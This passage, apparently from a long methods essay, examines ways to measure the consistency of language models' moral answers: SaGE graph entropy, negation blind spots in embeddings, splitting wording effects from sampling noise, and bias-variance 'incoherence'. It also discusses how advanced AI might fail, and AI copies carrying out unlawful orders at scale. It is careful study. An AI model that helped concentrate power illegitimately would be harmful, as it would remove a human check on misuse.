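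The closest use of semantic entropy itself on a matter of judgment is in school grading. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) computed it for a model's explanations of the grades it gave and compared it with the disagreement between human graders. The correlation was about 0.2 in both biology and English, so semantic entropy accounted for only 4 or 5 percent of the variation in human disagreement. If the same holds for moral questions, high semantic entropy would be a poor guide to which ones people disagree about.

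## Graph-based consistency scores

Graph-based scores keep the similarity of every pair of answers, whereas semantic entropy sorts answers into groups before counting them. Each answer is a node, each edge is weighted by the similarity of the two answers it connects, and a formula such as kernel language entropy reduces the graph to one number.

The simplest formula is the average edge. For n answers a₁ to aₙ,

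S̄ = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} sim(aᵢ, aⱼ).

If similarity is 1 for two answers with the same stance and 0 otherwise, the average similarity across pairs of answers equals pairwise agreement. A more complex score is worth computing only if it captures something that this average misses.

### How SaGE works

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, proposed a graph score for moral questions called Semantic Graph Entropy. The calculation has six steps:

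1. A language model, Vicuna-13B, writes five paraphrases of a question. A program keeps those that score above 0.8 on ParaScore, a measure that rewards similar meaning in different words.
2. The tested model answers each paraphrase.
3. Vicuna reads each question with its answer and writes a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong behavior that the answer seems to follow.
4. An encoder turns each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings gives the similarity of the two rules.
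5. Each node gets a weight f(vᵢ), the sum of its similarities to the nodes in the graph. Dividing by the total of all the weights gives the node's share, p(vᵢ).
6. The graph entropy is −Σ p(vᵢ) log p(vᵢ). The program scales it by an average over the edges, divides it by log n, and subtracts the result from 1.

A higher score should mean more consistent answers. It is also possible to skip the third step and compare the answers themselves.

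The rule of thumb, the most distinctive part of the method, removes disclaimers and repetition that would otherwise make long answers look alike. It also reflects the reason for a stance. In the clerk example, one yes answer might become "You should follow instructions at work" and another "You should leave legal questions to judges". Both answers recommend carrying out the order, but their rules differ, so a score based on rules behaves more like grouping answers by reason than by stance.

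But a rule of thumb only shows how Vicuna interprets an answer, and is no evidence that the tested model followed that principle. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may vary from one generation to the next, which would make a model look less consistent than it is. Some rules also don't state the answer's stance directly. In one example from the prompt, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle and the answer is never, but the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", from which a reader has to infer the answer.

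### What the tests found

The team applied the method to 10,000 questions from an existing collection, the Moral Integrity Corpus. With the paraphrases, this produced a new dataset of 50,000 questions, the Moral Consistency Corpus. Eleven models answered them, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered only a tenth. Some of the average scores were:

| | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
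| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| OPT 125M | 0.243 | 0.252 |

All eleven models are several generations old, so these scores are only of historical interest. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because an earlier version, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), reports 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, the reverse of the later paper. The two models' other scores on answers are swapped as well, so one of the papers presumably has the labels mixed up.

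Bonagiri and colleagues conclude from the top score of 0.681 that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. However, a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. In their earlier paper, they also scored the paraphrased questions, which are supposed to mean the same thing, and the questions scored only 0.860. A model could therefore take the same stance every time and still score well below 1 because it worded its answers differently.

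To validate the score, annotators looked at pairs of answers to 500 questions and judged whether the two meant the same thing. They agreed closely with each other. The team then compared several automatic measures with these judgments. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares embeddings of the individual words. The correlations were:

| | On answers | On rules of thumb |
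|---|---|---|
| SaGE | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| BLEU | 0.391 | 0.412 |

SaGE correlated best with people's judgments, but its correlation on answers is only 0.039 higher than BERTScore's. With 500 items, the 95 percent margin around each correlation is about 0.06, so it would take a paired test to show that the difference is real. The validation sample is also unclear, because the earlier paper reports exactly the same four correlations on answers but describes 1,000 randomly selected questions instead of 500 chosen by hand. For rules of thumb, it reports a higher correlation, 0.696.

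In another experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues varied the temperature. A model's score fell as the temperature rose when it answered the same question five times, but hardly changed when it answered five paraphrases. They infer that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model, and that changing the sampling settings won't improve it. A narrower explanation that also fits the data is that rewording already makes the answers so different that more randomness has little effect on the score. Since the score compares texts, it doesn't show whether the stances changed.

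The main test can't distinguish models W and S because it samples only one answer per paraphrase. The most likely result for both is three yeses and one no, so a score based only on stance would be the same for both.

SaGE can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to values. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to keep a rule of thumb in mind, its score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. (The table of main results gives 0.478 for the same model without such a rule, on a different set of questions.) The model may have applied the rule more consistently, but its answers may also have repeated the rule's wording, which would make their embeddings more similar regardless of stance.

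### Checking the formula

The printed formula cannot have produced these scores. It defines the graph entropy as

I = λ Σ p(vᵢ) log p(vᵢ),

where λ is the sum of all the similarities divided by n(n − 1), and the score as 1 − I/log n. The logarithm of a share is never positive, so without a minus sign in front of the sum, I is never positive either, and the score can't fall below 1. Taken literally, the formula gives five identical answers a score of 2.25. The version of *SaGE* in the conference proceedings contains the same formula.

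Even with the minus sign added, five identical answers would score −0.25 and five unrelated ones 0.75, which is the wrong way round. This happens because λ measures similarity. Entropy is highest when all nodes have equal shares, which is true both when the answers are all identical and when they are all unrelated. The scaling factor has to distinguish these two cases, so it has to be an average distance (1 minus similarity).

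The earlier paper does scale by average distance. It also bases the node weights on distance, but it leaves out the division by log n, so five unrelated answers would score −0.61. Bonagiri and colleagues' conference slides likewise describe the edges as cosine distances and say that lower entropy means more consistency. The README file of the released *SaGE* code lists the steps without giving a formula. The most plausible reading combines the two papers:

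score = 1 − D · H / log n,

where D is the average distance between two answers and H is the graph entropy with its minus sign.

How much does the entropy add to the average? Suppose that five answers fall into groups, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The values below are calculations from the corrected formula with the earlier paper's node weights, not published results:

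| Group sizes | Average similarity | Entropy as share of maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | undefined | 1.000 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.600 | 86.1% | 0.655 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.400 | 98.7% | 0.408 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 0.300 | 96.3% | 0.326 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 0.200 | 99.5% | 0.204 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.100 | 99.4% | 0.105 |
| all different | 0.000 | 100% | 0.000 |

If the answers are identical, all distances are 0 and the shares are undefined, but the score is 1 because the average distance is 0. With the later paper's similarity-based weights, the three-to-two split has 98.9 percent of the maximum entropy and scores 0.407.

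The score stays close to the average similarity except when one answer differs from four others, and it ranks the seven cases in the same order as the average does. Real embeddings usually give similarities that are much closer together than 0 and 1, so the nodes' shares are more equal and the entropy is even closer to its maximum. For five answers, SaGE therefore adds little to average similarity.

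SaGE's small lead over BERTScore in the validation may come from a better encoder rather than from the graph, since the two metrics use different embeddings. To test whether the graph helps, SaGE would have to be compared with the plain average of its own cosine similarities. The published comparison doesn't include that average.

### Embeddings and negation

Any such average depends on how accurate the similarity scores are. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, using ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The sentence encoder they tested had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, slightly higher than BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The correlation was lower for real chatbot prompts than for questions about a short story (for example, 0.70 versus 0.91 with Llama 3.2 3B's answers). The study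 did not test moral questions, where a single word can reverse an answer's stance.

Encoders handle such reversals badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. Across nine encoders, the original's similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negation. Eight encoders rated the negation as closer, and the other rated the two equally.

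The example is worse than the average case. In a larger test, Cao compared how close each sentence was to its negation and to a second sentence that people had rated for similarity to the first. The encoders placed the negation closer about 23 percent of the time when people had rated the second sentence as nearly equivalent, and about half the time when they had rated it as roughly similar.

Longer text can make this worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a 44-word example sentence saying additional funding "may be available" for a university grant program. Negating the sentence gives a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing "may" to "may very well". Long moral answers could have the same problem, since the verdict may take up only a few words. Rules of thumb are shorter, but the prompt asks for a judgment such as "you should" followed by an action,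 so two opposite stances can become "You should carry out the order" and "You should not carry out the order". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that short pairs that differ only in a negation also get high similarities.

A consistency score based on such embeddings can be higher for a model that contradicts itself than for one that doesn't. Suppose two rules with the same stance in different words have a similarity of 0.90, and two rules that differ only by a "not" have a similarity of 0.95. A model that takes the same stance five times in different words scores 0.90, while a model that takes one stance three times and the opposite stance twice scores 0.93. These similarities are invented, but both fall within the range of Cao's example.

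This problem may affect SaGE less than the example suggests. Its encoder was further trained on sentence pairs labeled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, which could have taught it to separate opposites. Cao didn't test that encoder, and Bonagiri and colleagues don't report how it scores opposite rules. Users of the method could easily check this by negating a sample of the rules and comparing the similarities.

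Encoders can also be improved. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that further training on generated examples made an encoder much better at handling negation while keeping its general performance. Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. This improved the handling of negation considerably, but calculating the weights requires a set of paraphrases and negations.

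### Graphs of entailment and contradiction

A more direct remedy is to replace cosine similarity with a classifier's estimate of whether one answer entails or contradicts the other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey, describes three graph scores of this kind that Zhen Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024. One uses the sum of each node's edges and is another form of average similarity. Another measures how far the answers lie from their center when the graph is drawn in space. The third uses the eigenvalues λₖ of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the graph is:

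U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

If the answers form groups with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, U equals the number of groups. With intermediate similarities, U can fall between whole numbers. *Position* (2026) argues that graph scores in general are an implicit form of clustering, and describes U as an estimate of the effective number of meanings among the answers.

The choice of edge weight matters more for moral answers than for factual ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes the same scores once with the probability of entailment as the edge weight and once with 1 minus the probability of contradiction. In the clerk example, entailment edges would give five groups, one for each reason, just as strict entailment grouping does. Two yes answers with different reasons don't contradict each other, so contradiction edges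 would give two groups, one for each stance. Contradiction edges therefore let a researcher compare free-text answers by stance without listing the stances in advance.

Graph-based scores have weaknesses too. An overview that takes no position contradicts neither side, so it links the yes answers to the no answers. With two yes answers and two noes, U is 2, but adding one overview lowers it to 1.67, even though the overview is a third kind of answer. U also doesn't reflect group size, so it is 2 whether ten answers split five to five or nine to one. The proportion of contradictory pairs does differ, at 56 percent for the even split and 20 percent for the uneven one.

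A newer score uses both relations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, first group equivalent answers as semantic entropy does. They then draw an arrow from each specific answer to any more general answer that it entails, so "Yes, because following orders is her job" points to a bare "Yes". The most specific answers, called roots, take over the probability of the general answers they point to. The entropy of the roots' shares is the implication graph entropy, IGE. The final score, Logical Graph Uncertainty, is

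LGU = (1 + d) · IGE,

where d is the proportion of pairs of roots that can't both be true.

An invented example shows why this might suit moral answers. Two models each answer ten times:

| | Bare "Yes" | "Yes", orders are the job | "Yes", judges decide | "No" | Semantic entropy | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one stance | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.57 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Model with two stances | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.57 bits | 1.76 bits |

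Semantic entropy under strict entailment is the same for both models, because each has groups of four, three and three. For the model with one stance, the bare yeses support both reasons equally, and d is 0 because the reasons are compatible. For the other model, the roots have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and contradict each other, so d is 1 and the entropy doubles.

Dong and colleagues tested their score only on factual questions with short answers, using eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The score had the best average rank among the measures they compared, but came first in only about half of the individual comparisons. With Falcon 7B on questions from a search engine, it assigned more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for kernel language entropy and 68 percent for semantic entropy. Contradiction is symmetric by definition,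 but the classifier gave the same result for it in both directions 92.8 percent of the time.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't represent inferences that hold only until an exception comes up. Moral rules often have such exceptions. "Follow your manager's instructions" and "Don't break the law" conflict only when the instruction is illegal, so whether a graph links them depends on how much of the scenario the classifier takes into account.

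Other recent scores change the graph or the formula. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes structural entropy, which keeps the direction of entailment and is lower when the answers form a clear hierarchy. A model whose answers form two clear but opposed groups might therefore score as less uncertain than one whose answers are scattered. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) builds its graph from possible tokens instead of whole answers, with edges that show how little two tokens contradict each other. These scores also come from research on errors in factual answers, and their accuracy there is weak evidence of how well they would measure value consistency.

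*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) comes closest to a contradiction graph for moral answers. The researchers told three models, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reason within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. Each model answered three versions of a scenario. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and the researchers checked each of the three pairs of answers for contradictions. The score is the proportion of pairs that conflict.

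That proportion ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the school and the scenario. The top figure may rest on very few comparisons. Three pairs per scenario allow only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, but seven conflicts in nine pairs would give 78 percent. The three versions also raise slightly different moral tensions, so some of the conflicts may be reasonable responses to different questions. Still, a reader can see which two statements clash in each conflict, whereas a SaGE score of 0.6 doesn't show whether the model changed its stance, its reasons or only its wording.

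## Separating the effect of wording from sampling noise

A researcher who draws several samples for each of several paraphrases can separate the variation in stance due to wording from the variation due to sampling. The average entropy within each paraphrase measures the sampling part, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between paraphrases measures the wording part. The two add up exactly to the entropy of all the answers pooled together.

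### The entropy identity

Suppose there are K paraphrases, and a model takes stance c with probability pₖ(c) under paraphrase k. The pooled distribution M is the average of these K distributions. Their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from M is

(1/K) Σₖ D_KL(pₖ‖M) = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_c pₖ(c) log pₖ(c) − (1/K) Σₖ Σ_c pₖ(c) log M(c).

The first term on the right is the average entropy within the paraphrases, with its sign reversed. In the second term, the average of pₖ(c) over the paraphrases is M(c), so the term equals −Σ_c M(c) log M(c), which is the entropy of M. Rearranging gives

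H(M) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ D_KL(pₖ‖M).

The last term is the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can compare more than two distributions. It is also the mutual information between wording and stance, which measures how much knowing the paraphrase the model received reduces our uncertainty about its stance, on average, in bits.

For the two models in the clerk example, the identity gives:

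| | Pooled entropy | Within paraphrases | Between paraphrases | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0.88 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.70 bits | 80% |
| Model S | 0.88 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.03 bits | 4% |

Small samples make the first part too small and the second, the wording effect, too large. With five samples per paraphrase, a model like S would show a wording effect of about 0.13 bits by chance alone.

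Shuffling the answers shows whether an observed effect is larger than chance would produce. We repeatedly assign the 20 answers at random to four groups of five and recompute the divergence. With W's 14 yeses and six noes, only about one shuffle in 650 gives a divergence as high as 0.70 bits. S's six noes are spread as evenly as possible over the four paraphrases, so no shuffle can give a divergence lower than S's 0.03 bits.

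### Moral scenarios of low and high ambiguity

Scherrer and colleagues measured both the effect of wording and sampling noise in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their clear-cut scenarios include whether to slow down for a pedestrian or hit them, and their ambiguous ones include whether to help a terminally ill mother die. They put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. At temperature 1, they sampled five answers per form for the clear-cut scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones.

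Their uncertainty measure, QF-E, is the average entropy within the question forms. Their consistency measure, QF-C, is 1 minus the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence between the forms. The pooled entropy equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C), by the identity. W would have a QF-E of 0.18 and a QF-C of 0.30, so it would count as certain but inconsistent. S would have a QF-E of 0.85 and a QF-C of 0.97, so it would count as uncertain but consistent.

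Both patterns appeared among the models of 2023. On the clear scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action, but six of the smallest had high pooled entropy. Three of these, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were certain under each question form but changed their answers with the template or the order of the actions. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain under every form. Judged by pooled entropy alone, all six would have seemed to have the same problem.

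On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average pooled entropy of 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave some of these models a leaning that carried over to ambiguous cases. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

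The threshold for consistency was also lenient. A model counted as certain if its QF-E was below about 0.7 and as consistent if the divergence was below 0.4 bits. A model that chose one action 85 percent of the time under three forms and 15 percent of the time under the other three would have a QF-E of 0.61 and a divergence of 0.39 bits. It would therefore count as both certain and consistent, even though its preference reversed with the form.

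Ambiguity made little difference to how inconsistent the models were across question forms. By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which used templates from the same study, found that changing the question type markedly lowered consistency on ambiguous scenarios. The difference in measures may explain this. The later study counted matching answers, and a model's answers change easily when it is nearly undecided.

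The split also depends on how much weight each form gets. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six forms equally, and note that other weights can lead to different conclusions. If only one user in a hundred sent W the fourth paraphrase and the rest were divided equally among the other three, the wording effect would fall from 0.70 to 0.15 bits. To learn how a model behaves in use, a researcher would need weights based on what users write.

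### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two related metrics for models that sort texts into categories. Sensitivity is the entropy of the answers to one text, pooled over many rephrasings of the instructions and divided by its maximum. Consistency compares two different texts that belong in the same category. If p and q are the models' pooled answer distributions for the two texts, it equals

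1 − ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|.

Unlike sensitivity, consistency can only be measured with correct answers, because they identify which texts belong in the same category. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific papers into seven fields using 30 versions of a simple prompt, its sensitivity was only 0.04, but its consistency was 0.48. Rewording the prompt hardly changed where the model put a given paper, but the model often put two papers from the same field in different categories.

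Applied to values, consistency would mean treating like cases alike. A model might always refuse one unlawful order and always carry out another that breaks the same law, however each is worded. Its sensitivity would be zero, and only comparing the two orders would reveal the difference.

Sensitivity is a pooled entropy, so it normally combines wording effects with sampling noise. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the entropy within each prompt nearly zero and leaves only the wording effect. At temperature 0, W would score 0.81 and S would score 0, whereas both would score 0.88 at temperature 1.

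But temperature 0 also distorts the size of the wording effect. If a model's probability of yes is 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, its answer at temperature 0 changes from yes to no and its sensitivity is 1, even though the divergence between the two distributions is only 0.0003 bits. The change from 0.95 to 0.55 in the earlier example is much larger but gives a sensitivity of 0. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from the researcher Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may only move variance from the samples of a question to the differences between questions.

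### Variance components

Variance splits in the same way as entropy. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, the pooled answers of both W and S have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For W, 0.04 of this is within paraphrases and 0.17 is between them. For S, 0.20 is within and 0.01 is between. Wording therefore accounts for 81 percent of the variance for W and 5 percent for S, almost the same shares as with entropy.

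Variance is less convenient than entropy when there are many unordered stances, but one advantage is that statisticians know how to remove its small-sample bias. After that correction, the wording component is 0.22 for W and slightly below zero for S, and researchers would normally report the value for S as zero.

The second advantage is that variance extends easily to a whole test. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of single answers into components. With many items, and the same set of templates for every item, the division is

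σ²_total = σ²_item + σ²_prompt + σ²_item×prompt + σ²_residual.

The item component reflects how the model's stance varies across questions. The prompt component reflects templates that push all answers in the same direction, for example toward no. The interaction reflects wordings that affect some items more than others, and the residual is mostly sampling noise. If a researcher instead writes separate paraphrases for each item, the prompt component and the interaction cannot be separated, because no wording applies to more than one item.

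Separating the interaction from the residual requires repeated samples. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses a similar model for judges' scores, used three runs per combination because noise can't be measured with only one.

Repeating a single prompt isn't enough either. In a pilot study for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a model judge gave the same scores in two runs, so its reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a bad judge that also repeated its scores would have had the same coefficient.

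### More paraphrases or more samples?

The components also show how to spend a limited budget. If a researcher tests N items with V prompt variants each and R samples per variant, the error variance of the average score is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_residual/(NVR).

This is a simplified version of a formula from Messing, without the terms for judges and temperature. More samples reduce only the last term. For a single item, with both kinds of wording effect combined into σ²_wording, it becomes

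σ²_wording/V + σ²_residual/(VR).

VR is the total number of answers. If the budget allows 20 answers, the second term is σ²_residual/20 however the researcher divides them, but the first term shrinks with every additional paraphrase. Using the variances above as the true values, the standard error of the estimated share of yes answers would be:

| | 1 paraphrase, 20 samples | 4 paraphrases, 5 samples each | 20 paraphrases, 1 sample each |
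|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Model S | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If paraphrases take no effort to write, the best way to estimate the average is therefore to draw one sample from each. But W and S can't be separated with only one sample per paraphrase, so a study that measures both needs at least two samples for some of its paraphrases.

Paraphrases also cost something, since someone has to write them and check their meaning. If one paraphrase costs as much as q samples, the most efficient number of samples per paraphrase is

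R = √(q · σ²_residual/σ²_wording).

With q = 20, this gives about 2 samples per paraphrase for W and 20 for S. A small pilot study can provide rough values for the two variances.

Published results mostly favor using more varied prompts over repeating the same ones. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) studied whether models recommend particular brands, a field where people commonly ask each question five times and average the answers. Didenko and colleagues report that increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 in Żatuchin's fitted model raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, only from 0.347 to 0.365. On MMLU, Messing found that repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following a plan based on a pilot study. That plan added items first, then prompt variants once the items ran out.

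These tests covered brand recommendations and knowledge, so the proportions may differ for values. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested uses for plastic bottles, and variation among repeated answers made up 11 to 34 percent of the total.

The post *In other words* describes a small, five-day project in mid-2026 that compared the effects of rewording and repetition on behavior closer to values. The team tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy, running each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times. Rewording changed nearly every model's sycophancy score by more than repetition did. The difference was less clear on the other two tests, and each test had only two or three original prompts, so the team describe their data as noisy.

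### Bias, variance and incoherence

When a question has a right answer, researchers can also separate errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to study how advanced AI systems might fail. They contrast a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal with one that behaves unpredictably. Their starting point is a standard decomposition:

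error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same errors every time and 1 when all of its error comes from scatter.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally drawing at least 30 samples per question. On the two knowledge tests, the worked examples in the prompt also differed between samples, so the variance combines sampling noise with an effect of the prompt. Applied this way, the measure would give W and S the same score.

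Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in all of these settings. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

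Critics on LessWrong objected to the word "incoherence". In a 2026 post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper shifts between its technical definition and the everyday meaning. The technical measure can mislead because it is a ratio. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, its incoherence rises from 33 to 60 percent even though its answers are less scattered. The paper notes that a model can have a lower error rate but a higher error-incoherence.

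A critic described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth, whose incoherence would be over 99.9 percent, and asked why that should be reassuring. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He also argued that simple, measurable definitions are better predictors than thought experiments. His answer is reasonable for this example, but the model is reassuring because its total error is tiny, and its high incoherence adds little reassurance.

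*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take longer are also harder, so they compared shorter and longer responses to the same question. The longer ones were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't show that length causes the incoherence, because a model might reason longer on attempts where it is less sure. A third post, *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the variance combines failures with different causes and remedies.

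### A written policy in place of the right answer

The entropy identity doesn't require a right answer, but bias can only be measured against a target. Hägele and colleagues therefore measured only variance when models answered safety questions in their own words. To measure bias on a value question, researchers have to choose a target, such as a developer's written policy on which requests its model should refuse. Bias then means systematic departure from the policy, which isn't necessarily a moral error because the policy may be wrong.

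The choice of target can reverse the result. In the clerk example, both models carry out the order in 70 percent of samples. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the squared error divides as follows:

| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy requires refusal | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Policy requires compliance | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |

The same answers count as mostly biased under one policy and mostly incoherent under the other. The variance doesn't depend on the policy, and a researcher can divide it into a part due to wording and a part due to sampling noise. These are 0.17 and 0.04 for W, and 0.01 and 0.20 for S. Separating bias, wording and sampling noise suggests different remedies for the two models. Someone who wants the models to refuse would have to correct the bias in both, but would also need to find the wording that changes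 W's answer and give S a firmer stance under every wording.

To serve as a target, a policy also has to specify how the model should respond. Many policies either omit euthanasia or require the model to present both sides. If the policy requires both sides, the target is a balanced overview, and a plain yes departs from it. If developers want a model to represent a range of views, the target could be a distribution, such as half yes and half no. The researcher would then compare the model's overall split with that distribution and would no longer count variation among samples as error.

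Using the model's own majority answer as the target avoids the need for a policy, but a model that always gave the same harmful answer would then have zero error.

### When a changed answer is not a fault

All of these calculations attribute any difference in answers between paraphrases to wording, even when the difference is justified. Suppose the fourth paraphrase of the clerk question called the order "unlawful" and the other three called it "of doubtful legality". W's switch from yes to no would then be a sensible response to a different question, and its 0.70 bits would not indicate instability.

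Researchers can reduce this risk by limiting what may vary. Messing requires all variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Even so, small differences in meaning can remain. For example, *In other words* reports that presenting a prompt as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. Some people would call this framing a change of tone, but others would say a hypothetical question reasonably calls for a different answer.

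People's answers can provide a comparison for a model's. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports answers from 132 people about 20 moral scenarios, each with a base version and three variations. Each participant saw only one version of a scenario, as a model does in a fresh conversation. The researchers calculated the proportion who chose to break a moral rule under each version. If a variation shifts that proportion by 20 percentage points, a similar shift in a model's answers is weak evidence of a fault.

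If everyone answered every scenario, about 33 people would see each of the four versions. The margin of error for a single proportion would then be up to 17 percentage points, too wide to detect small shifts. People also respond to irrelevant wording, so a model's sensitivity can match theirs without being justified.

A test can include changes that should affect the model's answer as well as changes that should not. If the second prompt in a pair adds that a court has struck down the clerk's order, a model that still answers yes every time has a divergence of zero when it should be higher.

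## Correlation between instances and the number of independent decisions

Misusing power on a large scale has usually required many people to cooperate. A government that wants to use force against its own citizens needs soldiers to carry out the orders, officials to process the paperwork and technicians to keep the systems running, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Copies of one AI model could do much of this work, and a model that accepts an unlawful order in one conversation may accept it in all of them.

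One reply is that developers can train the model to refuse. Anthropic has written a constitution that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, Anthropic uses it to instruct Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The blog Open Thinkering reports that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

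Unlike soldiers, who each decide alone, a thousand instances of Claude share the same training. For harmful requests, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and calls the model's decisions "more like policies than individual choices". A uniform policy can be a stronger check than many people deciding separately, because an official can replace the few people who refuse, but replacing one instance with another doesn't help if the model always refuses.

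A policy can also fail everywhere at once. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the constitution covers only general-access models, and notes that Anthropic told TIME it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. For such models, the check depends on the people who decide how to train them, who are far fewer than the soldiers in an army.

People aren't fully independent either. Soldiers, for example, share training and commanders, and they watch what the others do. People and copies of a model therefore differ in their degree of independence, and we need a number to compare them.

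### Independence given the prompt and across prompts

Samples from one fixed prompt are independent because each copy starts a new conversation and makes its own random draws, unless the server reuses the same random seed for every copy. If we treat the sample proportions of models W and S as their true probabilities, every copy of S that receives the first paraphrase of the clerk question answers yes with probability 0.6, whatever the other copies answer. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that once we know the prompt and the model's probabilities, one copy's answer doesn't help us predict another's.

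If we don't know the prompt, seeing one copy's answer can help a lot in predicting another's. Suppose we send two copies of W the same paraphrase, picked at random from the four. Each copy says yes with probability 0.7 overall. If their answers were also independent when the prompt is unknown, both would say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The actual probability is (1² + 1² + 0.8² + 0²)/4 = 0.66. A yes from the first copy rules out the fourth paraphrase, which raises the probability of a second yes from 70 to 94 percent. For S, a first yes raises it only from 70 to 71 percent.

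Copies of W are therefore conditionally independent given the prompt, but not marginally independent when averaged over prompts. They don't influence each other, but they all draw from one answer distribution, which changes with the prompt. An engineer who knows the prompt and the probabilities can treat the copies' answers as independent. Someone who hopes the copies will resist orders that nobody has written yet has to consider all the prompts that might come, and across those prompts the answers are correlated.

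### Deriving the number

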